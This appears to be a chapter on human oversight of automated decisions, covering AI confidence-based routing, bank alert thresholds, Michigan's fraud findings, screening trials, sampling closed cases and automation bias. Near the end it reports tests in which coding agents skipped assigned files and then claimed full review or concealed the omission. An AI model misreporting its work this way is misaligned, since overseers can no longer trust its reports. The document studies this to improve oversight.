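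How much review a system needs therefore depends on how often it is wrong and whether its confidence drops when it is. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. An audit might check whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in it. If the confidence met a threshold, the verdict was accepted; otherwise, it went to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

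GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% for the model and its reviewers together, GPT-5.4 had to pass 39.2% of cases to a person, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was the better guide to its errors. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence is no guide and 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly, Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.4 0.60. Across all 16 systems, this score had almost no correlation with accuracy.

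The combined result is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers.

Sonnet 5's verdict stood in 70.4% of cases, and about 84% of those verdicts were right. GPT-5.4's verdict stood in 60.8% of cases, and about 78% of those were right. No clinician reviewed the remaining cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Both are well above 76% because they required a safety margin and a statistical lower bound above the target. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail.

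Comparing how much review two systems need at a single target can mislead, so a buyer should compare them at several. At one target, Qwen-3.7-Plus needed a person to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, even though the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were right. Qwen's stated confidences left no usable threshold close to the target, so the threshold had to overshoot it, which sent more cases to review.

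The Gemini models were the clearest example of confidence scores that can't be used to decide which cases a person sees. Their scores were 100% in up to 73% of cases, although they were right in only about 71% of all cases. No threshold can separate cases with the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different scores, and the only setting that met the target sent every case to a person.

An accuracy target of 76% would also be low for most compliance work, and raising it soon eliminates most of the reduction in human review. To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to reviewers. No routing rule in the study could have exceeded 90% accuracy, because the study assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate.

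*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* adds a safety rule that escalates a highly uncertain alert even if its probability is slightly below the cost threshold. This helps with alerts near the threshold, but not with an alert that the model wrongly and confidently scores at 0.01%. To catch those, the bank needs routing conditions that do not come from the model, such as a blank country field, a new type of customer or a newly opened payment route. A person should see some of the cases that meet these conditions, however low the score.

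### Thresholds that hid reportable cases

In June 2026 the brokerage Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $7.5 million over a threshold that its own tests had given it reason to question for years. Merrill used Event Processor, the monitoring software of its owner, Bank of America. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), the software grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators examined only groups that scored 20 or more. A lower score could rise if further alerts joined the group, but alerts in uninvestigated groups dropped out once they were 13 months old.

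The scored groups contained employee referrals as well as automated alerts, so if a cashier reported a suspicion and its group scored 19, nobody would investigate it.

Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the threshold of 20 to estimate how many would lead to a suspicious activity report. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that certain groups below the threshold had high rates of reportable cases, and some had higher rates than groups above it. The threshold nevertheless stayed at 20 until December 2023.

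If a group below the threshold is more likely to be reportable than one above it, the score ranks them in the wrong order. Lowering the threshold brings in that group, but it also brings in every other group with the same score, including the harmless ones. The cost rule would instead route each type of group by its own measured rate of reportable cases. Merrill had some of the information it needed for this, because it had already learned from its samples which types were producing reportable cases.

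The uninvestigated activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included apparently structured cash deposits, large round-number transfers and activity in accounts whose owners had been the subject of earlier reports. Merrill settled without admitting the findings. The bank told Private Banker International that it maintains rigorous practices and continually reviews its systems.

US brokerages must report transactions that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are criminal. The SEC concluded that the sampling results had given Merrill reason to suspect such transactions. A bank can use the cost rule to decide where to look, but once it has found a group of reportable cases, the expense of investigating them is a weak excuse for ignoring them.

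Community Federal Savings Bank in New York had a different problem: its thresholds had not kept up with changes in its business. According to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*, the bank held only about $866 million in assets but provided US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issued Crypto.com's prepaid card. Its payment processing had grown quickly since 2020 and included cross-border transfers.

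In May 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published an order against a bank it supervises, *In the Matter of Community Federal Savings Bank*. The OCC found that the bank had not adequately adjusted its monitoring filters and thresholds to its risks. It also found faults in the "logic, data, and methodology" of the bank's automated triage system, which caused the system to close "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including alerts it should have escalated. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

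The very high percentage is the share of all incoming alerts that the system closed, not the share of closures that were wrong. The OCC published neither figure. A high closure rate could be right if nearly all the alerts were harmless, but the OCC objected that faults in the system had produced this one. It ordered a look-back to find activity that the bank should have reported.

Suppose a bank set its threshold when one in 1,000 of the alerts below it was reportable. At $10,000 per missed report, the expected loss from closing an alert unreviewed was $10, less than the $40 cost of reviewing it. If cross-border business raises the rate to one in 100, the expected loss becomes $100. The software still closes alerts with the same scores, and the number of closures would not show the change. A bank should therefore retest its thresholds whenever it adds a product, a type of customer or a country,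 rather than wait for the next annual review.

Merrill's sampling had found the problem, but it did not lead to a new threshold for more than three and a half years. A routing rule needs an owner with the authority to change it, and that person must act when the share of reportable cases among those below the threshold reaches an agreed rate. The bank should agree on that rate before the sample results arrive, when nobody yet knows how many extra analysts a new threshold will require.

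### Fraud findings with and without an investigator

The errors at Merrill and Community Federal were missed cases, whereas Michigan's software generated accusations. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, identified suspected fraud by benefit claimants and assessed penalties. It decided some cases entirely by computer and started others before passing them to an investigator.

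The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

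The 93% error rate that news reports often give comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported before the agency had finished.

Under the cost rule, a person should have reviewed all 40,195 cases. With an 85% chance that the finding was wrong, even $100 of harm to the claimant would have justified a $40 review, and a fraud penalty can do far more harm than that to someone without a job. Decisions that accuse people or take away money they live on are the strongest candidates for routing by consequence. In August 2015 the agency stopped using the computer to decide such cases, and trained staff have made all the findings since.

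The difference between 85% and 44% does not measure what the investigators achieved. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the ones investigators saw may have been stronger or weaker from the start. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud.

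The 44% figure is more useful for designing supervision because it shows how much error can remain after staff become involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published halfway through the review of these cases, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged an employer's quarterly wage figure over the weeks of the quarter.

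A claimant might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads that pay over the whole quarter at $500 a week, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden eight weeks of pay. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

An investigator who relied on the same average would have reached the same wrong result, however many cases the agency sent to staff. A weekly wage record from the employer or a conversation with the claimant could have helped. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency changed its finding after it contacted the claimant and got new information. A routing rule should therefore specify what information the reviewer will get that the software lacked.

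### A trial in which triage improved detection

The strongest evidence in favour of automated triage comes from medicine. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

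Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group did not have a higher rate of false positives. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical AI, adds that the number of human readings fell by 44%. Having people read more cases therefore does not always reduce misses, and human attention may do more good if the software directs it to the right cases.

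A bank cannot apply the result directly, for several reasons. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so someone still looked at every examination in the AI group. At Merrill and the invented bank, nobody looked at cases with low scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas, and the trial cannot separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of the routing.

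The researchers also counted missed cancers. When screening misses a cancer, the woman often develops symptoms and receives a diagnosis before her next appointment. There were 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference may be due to chance, but Gommers and colleagues could rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI. Without the later diagnoses, they would have known only how many cancers each group found. Banks seldom get such later evidence about the alerts they close.

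A Spanish trial came closer to what banks do. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which AI classified low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists also read all 31,301 women's mammograms in the usual way, which could show whether the AI procedure would have missed cancers. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also called back about 15% more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's preset limit.

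A bank could introduce automated triage in the same way. For the first few months, the software would record which alerts it would have closed, while analysts still reviewed every alert without seeing its decisions. The bank would learn how many reportable cases of each type the software would have closed before any customer or investigator depended on those decisions. The bank would have to pay for a full review throughout the trial, which would reveal only the cases that the analysts recognised. The trial would also test the threshold only against the customers and payments of those months, so the results would become less reliable as the bank's business changed.

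## Finding errors among the cases nobody reviewed

Analysts stop reviewing every alert when the trial ends and the software starts closing alerts for real. The bank can then check the closures through below-threshold sampling, in which people examine a random sample of the cases that the system closed or never flagged.

Results from the reviewed cases cannot replace a sample of the cases closed without review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this by comparing a situation where some of the closed cases are harmless with one where all of them are reportable. Analysts who open only the escalated cases would find the same things in both situations, so their findings alone put no limit on the number of missed cases.

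### Drawing and judging the sample

The bank first has to decide which group of cases to check. The invented bank's 180,000 closed alerts are an obvious choice, but they leave out every transaction that never raised an alert. Those transactions are numerous and so rarely reportable that a random sample would find very little. A bank can instead lower a rule's threshold in a test environment and have people examine the extra alerts. *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), advises institutions with larger transaction volumes to consider this "below-the-line" testing. The stated aims are better calibration and fewer false positives, but the testing also finds cases that the current threshold misses.

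Below-the-line testing usually covers cases just under the threshold. It helps the bank decide whether to move the threshold, but it will not find a harmful pattern that the model scores close to zero. To estimate the total number of missed cases, the bank must give every closed alert a known chance of selection, whatever its score. A computer should select the cases at random, because a manager who picks typical cases, or takes the first 1,800 of the year, may leave out the ones that went wrong.

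The reviewers should not know what the system decided. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers measure their document searches, compares informed reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer correctly only when the person asking knew the answer. A reviewer who knows that the system closed every alert in the batch has a similar cue. The bank can remove that cue by hiding the scores and mixing the closed alerts with alerts that triage passed on. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, the software hid the model's answer until the human reader had committed to their own.

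Reviewers then decide independently whether each case should be reported. They need the skill to make that decision and, where possible, access to the original records, so that they do not rely on the same data feed as the system.

### What a sample can show

If 0.5% of the closed alerts are reportable, the chance that a random sample of *n* alerts contains none of them is 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 598 alerts, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But finding one error gives only a very rough estimate of the total, because one in 598 is compatible with anything from about eight to nearly 1,700 wrongly closed alerts.

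A sample with no errors doesn't show that the unreviewed cases have none. If 300 sampled alerts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 1,800 of the 180,000 alerts. The exact 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The rule of three, which divides three by the sample size, gives almost the same answer. The invented bank, with its 900 wrong closures, would have a 22% chance of finding none in a sample of 300.

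Suppose the bank samples 1,800 alerts instead and finds nine errors. The best estimate is 900 wrong closures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 410 to 1,710. At $40 a review, the sample costs $72,000. A sample four times as large, with four times as many errors, would narrow the interval to about 630 to 1,250 and cost $288,000. The total number of alerts hardly affects how precisely the bank can measure the error rate, so a small bank needs nearly as large a sample as a big one.

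Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to select documents to give the other side in a lawsuit. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its searches had left out and found two relevant ones. That rate implies about 490 relevant documents among all the documents left out, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,780.

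Without further assumptions, no method requires much less review than sampling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of closed cases an auditor must examine is proportional to the total number of closed cases divided by the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out. To rule out 100 misses among 180,000 alerts, the bank would have to sample about 5,400 and find no errors.

A bank that spreads 1,800 reviews over a year examines 150 alerts a month. That is too few to estimate each month's error rate, but enough to give a rough warning if the rate rises sharply. At an error rate of 0.5%, reviewers would find three or more errors in only about 4% of months. If a faulty update raised the rate to 2%, they would find that many in about 58% of months.

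The bank should decide in advance what result will lead to a change, and it should test any change on a fresh sample. Suppose staff write a new rule that catches all nine errors. If they test it on the same 1,800 alerts, they will find no remaining errors, but only because they designed the rule around those nine.

### A bank that stopped testing

The U.S. Bank case shows that below-threshold tests can be very informative but achieve little if managers dislike the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from its six most productive monitoring rules. From 2007, it had investigators examine a sample of the alerts immediately below those limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report.

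Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank, which had about 30 investigators, stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014. A later look-back, mostly covering six-month periods, found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. The bank filed 1,528 reports late as a result.

The 50% rate applied only to alerts just below the limits, so U.S. Bank could not have used it to estimate how many of all the suppressed alerts were reportable. But it did not need a precise total to act. With the costs assumed for the invented bank, a group of alerts is worth reviewing once about 0.5% of them are reportable, and U.S. Bank had found a rate 100 times higher. As at Merrill Lynch, sampling found reportable cases below the threshold, but the bank did not change the threshold.

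Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes a better arrangement in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). One Hong Kong bank used a machine-learning model to close low-risk alerts, had staff check samples of the closed alerts, and tracked the percentage closed wrongly. The paper doesn't give that percentage or the sample size.

### Sampling rare and costly errors

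A simple random sample can miss the errors in a small group of cases, even if they are common in that group. At the invented bank, 90 of the 900 closed alerts on student accounts were reportable. A random sample of 1,800 of the bank's closed alerts would include about nine student alerts and have a 40% chance of including none of the 90 reportable ones.

Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the unreviewed cases into groups and drawing a separate sample from each. The bank can then take more cases from groups where it suspects errors or where an error would do more harm.

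| Closed alerts | Number | Sampled | Errors found | Alerts each one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student accounts | 900 | 200 | 20 | 4.5 | 90 |
| All others | 179,100 | 1,600 | 7 | 111.9 | 784 |
| Total | 180,000 | 1,800 | 27 | | 874 |

Without the weights, the estimate from 27 errors in 1,800 alerts would be 2,700 wrong closures, three times the true number. The estimated total is about as precise as it was with a simple random sample, but the bank now knows that roughly 6% to 15% of the closed student alerts are reportable, which is enough reason to start sending student alerts to human reviewers.

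Weighting also made a large difference in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which tested a rule for selecting research papers. The rule included 1,870 records and excluded 840, and a rater judged 120 from each group without knowing which group each record came from. In the raw sample, the rule found 87.2% of the eligible records and correctly excluded 70.8% of the ineligible ones. After weighting, the figures were 93.8% and 52.1%.

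A bank can also define the groups by score. *Counting the Uncounted* sampled most heavily from cases that its model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, because reading the obvious ones would have added little. It also took 100 cases from above that range and 25 from below it. A sample should always include some low-scoring cases, because reading them is the only way to find those the model wrongly scored low.

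### When the sample reviewers are wrong

These calculations assume the sample reviewers' decisions are correct, which is optimistic. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analysed a review of documents from opioid litigation. The first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents a subject expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers accepted. Experts are also inconsistent. In earlier work that Cormack and Grossman cite, one archivist judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he marked relevant at least once, he marked only 60% to 81% relevant both times, depending on the category.

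When errors are rare, false alarms by the reviewers can distort the estimate more than their misses do. Suppose they recognise 80% of reportable alerts but also call 1% of harmless alerts reportable. In a sample of 1,800 with nine real errors, they would find about seven and add 18 false ones. The bank would then estimate 2,500 wrong closures instead of 900. If it knows both rates, it can correct the result:

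true error rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Here that is (1.4% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 0.5%. But the correction is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the bank used 1.2% instead of 1%, the result would fall by half.

It is safer to have senior investigators decide again on all 25 alerts that the reviewers called reportable, which removes most of the false alarms. They should also re-examine a random sample of the alerts that the reviewers passed as harmless. To adjust for the remaining misses, the bank can divide its estimate by the reviewers' catch rate. It can measure that rate with seeded cases, whose right answers it already knows. The same adjustment applies when a sample contains no errors. If reviewers catch 80% of reportable cases and find none in 300 alerts, there could still be about 2,250 wrong closures, rather than the unadjusted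 1,800.

A sample of automatic closures also excludes alerts that analysts opened and wrongly dismissed. If the invented bank counted only the cases missed in triage, it would conclude that it had reported 64% of reportable cases, when the true figure is 55%.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association for legal document specialists, gives a real example of this gap. A sample of the documents one system had discarded contained nothing relevant, so the system reported that it had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who judged a random sample of all the documents put the figure at 64%. It was lower because human reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that the software had shown them.

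The same thing happened in an Irish lawsuit. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of sampling in that case. Sampling only the discarded documents gave "inconsistent and improbably high" results. In one instance, according to ACEDS, this method suggested that the review had found 94% of the relevant documents, compared with 65% when the sample also covered documents that people had reviewed. US courts in at least two large cases have since rejected plans to sample only the discarded documents. A bank should likewise sample automatic closures, analysts' dismissals and filed reports.

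### Other ways to find errors

Some errors come to light without a sample. The methods below cost less per case, but each one finds only certain kinds of failure.

| Method | Failures it can reveal | Failures it usually leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Wrong accusations, blocked payments and refused claims | Missed crime, and mistakes that nobody contests |
| Inquiries from police or other institutions | Missed customers whom someone else suspects | Crime that nobody else has noticed |
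| Reconciliation of record counts | Records lost between systems | Wrong contents, bad rules and bad scores |
| Drift monitoring | Changes in data, scores or closures | Errors present from the start |
| A second model | Cases on which the models disagree | Errors that both models make |

A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right. Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 fraud findings that Michigan reviewed, yet the state reversed about 70% of them.

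Police inquiries are most useful if the bank treats each one as a test of its monitoring. Staff can look up the customer's past alerts and find out at which step the bank missed the customer. They should count inquiries that follow from the bank's own reports separately, because those concern customers it has already caught. A rising number of inquiries can also be a warning. FinCEN found that in 2009, U.S. Bank's anti-money laundering officer projected that inquiries would grow by 123% while alerts grew by 47%. But an increase may only reflect a change in police priorities.

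Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, US authorities can ask banks to search their records for named suspects. A bank can then check whether any customers named in a request were the subject of alerts it closed earlier. The OCC found that Community Federal Savings Bank had violated the rules for handling these requests, so the bank was neglecting an outside check while its triage system was wrongly closing alerts.

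Reconciliation, a comparison between systems, would have exposed the partial data feed at UBS. The invented bank should also check that its 200,000 alerts equal the 180,000 closed plus the 20,000 passed to analysts, since an alert in neither group has been lost. The HKMA found that most of the banks it examined reconciled their data regularly, some daily. It had earlier found that a few banks lost track of critical data when they changed their core systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring.

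The HKMA also rebuilt the banks' monitoring rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as intended. A test like this can find programming errors but not flaws in the specifications themselves.

Drift is a change in a system's data or results over time. The invented bank raises about 16,700 alerts a month and closes 90% of them. If alerts were independent, chance would typically move that share by about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise to 91% would be worth investigating. Alerts often come in clusters, so the bank should check how much the share has varied in the past before deciding how large a change to investigate. The banks in the HKMA's review generally re-examined their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method. A steady closure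 rate doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the rate would also be steady if the model had always missed the student accounts.

A second model can score the same cases as the first, and people can then review the cases where the two disagree. In comments to FinTech Global, the compliance software firm Flagright recommends this as a way to find false negatives. Suppose a second model flags 2,000 of the 180,000 closed alerts, and people find 300 reportable cases among them. The bank has found a third of its missed cases by reviewing about 1% of the closed alerts, but it can't estimate the other 600 from this result. It still needs to review a random sample of the remaining closed alerts to do that.

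### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably not much larger than the number already caught.

Suppose reviewers A and B independently examine the same batch of closed alerts. A finds 60 errors, B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. B has therefore found 40 of A's 60, or two thirds. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 50 errors are two thirds of the total:

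estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75.

Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so they probably both missed about five others. With small numbers, a version by the statistician Chapman is more reliable. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 74.9 here. It also gives an answer when the reviewers find no errors in common, a case where the simple formula would divide by zero.

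The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kind of error. Suppose the batch also contains 75 reportable wires that neither reviewer can recognise because the destination country is missing from the file. The counts remain 60, 50 and 40, so the formula still gives 75, but the true total is 150 and the reviewers have missed 80 errors instead of five.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect in simulated software inspections. Each document had 30 defects. When all were easy to find and both inspectors were skilled, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was exactly right. When 20 of the 30 were hard for both inspectors to find, the median estimate was about 14, which is 53% too low. The inspectors would have found about 12 defects, so anyone relying on the estimate would have expected two more when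 18 remained.

The formula can instead give too high a total if the reviewers specialise. If A concentrates on cash and B on wires, they will share few findings even if they have caught nearly everything. False findings that only one reviewer makes also raise the estimate, so someone should confirm each error before the bank counts it. If the reviewers have similar expertise and the errors are confirmed, the bank should treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

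## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

The analysts at the invented bank dismissed 400 of the 2,000 reportable cases they opened. A faulty file can cause such a mistake, but reviewers also approve wrong outputs when evidence of the error is on the screen. They may trust the system too much, lose concentration, keep their own judgment too close to the system's score, run out of time, lack the skill, or gain more from working quickly than from working carefully. A supervisor has to tell these causes apart because a remedy for one may not fix another. Training, for example, will not help an analyst who can read a trade invoice but has only five minutes for each case.

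### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an analyst might examine the furniture shop's five highlighted deposits and overlook a suspicious wire beside them. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the analyst might close the alert because the system recommends it, even though the file contradicts the system's reason.

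Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students did simple flight tasks on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a certain point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong prompt for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

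| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 correctly announced events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall results, but they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% without the aid. They also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. A bank that compared only overall accuracy before and after introducing an aid would see the improvement and overlook the new errors.

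On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They already knew it made mistakes, so telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may do little. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that two people working together followed as many wrong prompts and missed as many events as one person alone. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a second reviewer with no other task might still help. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt also did not reduce errors. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events.

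Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which pilots received a false engine fire message during a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire, and afterwards the pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose one.

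Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to remember seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. An analyst who writes up a decision afterwards could make the same mistake and, in good faith, describe evidence that was never in the file.

### When errors are rare

People can also miss something because they rarely see it. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported an experiment modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

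The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence can affect even an analyst who reads every page of a file.

Even experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during clinical work, where cancers are rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap among players of an airport security game, who spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only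 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. An alert also remains on screen if the analyst looks away. All of these studies tested searches of images. Reading a customer's file is a different task, though an analyst can stop too early there too.

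If analysts do miss more reportable cases when those cases are rare, the bank could underestimate how many alerts it wrongly closed. In the random sample of 1,800 closed alerts, only nine were reportable, or one in 200, compared with one in ten of the alerts that analysts normally open. Suppose that analysts catch 80% of reportable cases in their normal work but only 50% in the sample. They would find four or five of the nine. If the bank then corrected for misses with the 80% rate, it would estimate about 560 wrong closures instead of 900.

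Improving a system can make its reviewers less effective, which offsets part of the gain. Suppose a system gets 1,000 of 10,000 outputs wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, leaving 200. A better version gets only 100 wrong, but reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 50%, leaving 50. The final result is still much better, but uncaught errors have fallen only fourfold, while the system's own errors have fallen tenfold.

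### Scores and summaries that reviewers see first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number or judgement already seen. An anchored reviewer may read the whole file but interpret it in light of the system's score. The furniture shop's cash deposits look more ordinary beside a risk score of 12 than beside one of 90.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, those figures were 82% and 45%.

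In the later Swedish trial, screening with AI support detected a larger share of cancers. This is consistent with the 2023 result because, as with Skitka's aid, suggestions can improve average performance and still mislead people when they are wrong.

A written summary gives a reviewer more to anchor on than a score does. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, argues that experts are vulnerable to this because they judge work quickly by its familiar features. If a summary has the right structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone, an expert may accept it without looking further.

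The summary may also misstate what the agent did. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which coding agents skipped some of their assigned files in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose the omission. If an agent reports that it has checked all of a customer's accounts, the analyst should verify that claim too.

Explaining how the system works may not be enough to make people more critical. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment its authors ran, in which people received such an explanation and worked with an algorithm over several rounds. Participants still did not learn to disregard the algorithm's poor recommendations. In a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, cited in a policy brief by Walter (2023), participants could neither identify wrong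 recommendations nor improve them.

### Thirty-six people supervising a coding agent

Many organisations depend on people to catch AI agents' mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. They also cite *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment that followed reviewers step by step.

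Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could submit it only after it passed a set of automatic checks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the checks fail, and in the remaining two, it had an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them did not prove the code correct.

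Participants readily noticed errors that made the checks fail, but silent errors were much harder to notice. Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent error, and participants fixed the error in 28 of them (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from people who did nothing. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

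| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without this kind of targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people ran checks unrelated to what could go wrong in that task. They reran the example they had received or asked the agent to check its own code.

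In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code left the refunds out. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it immediately, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, an analyst can confirm the total of the furniture shop's deposits without learning anything about the company that received the wire.

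In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it. The UBS investigators who closed the alerts on stray foreign currency wires made a similar mistake.

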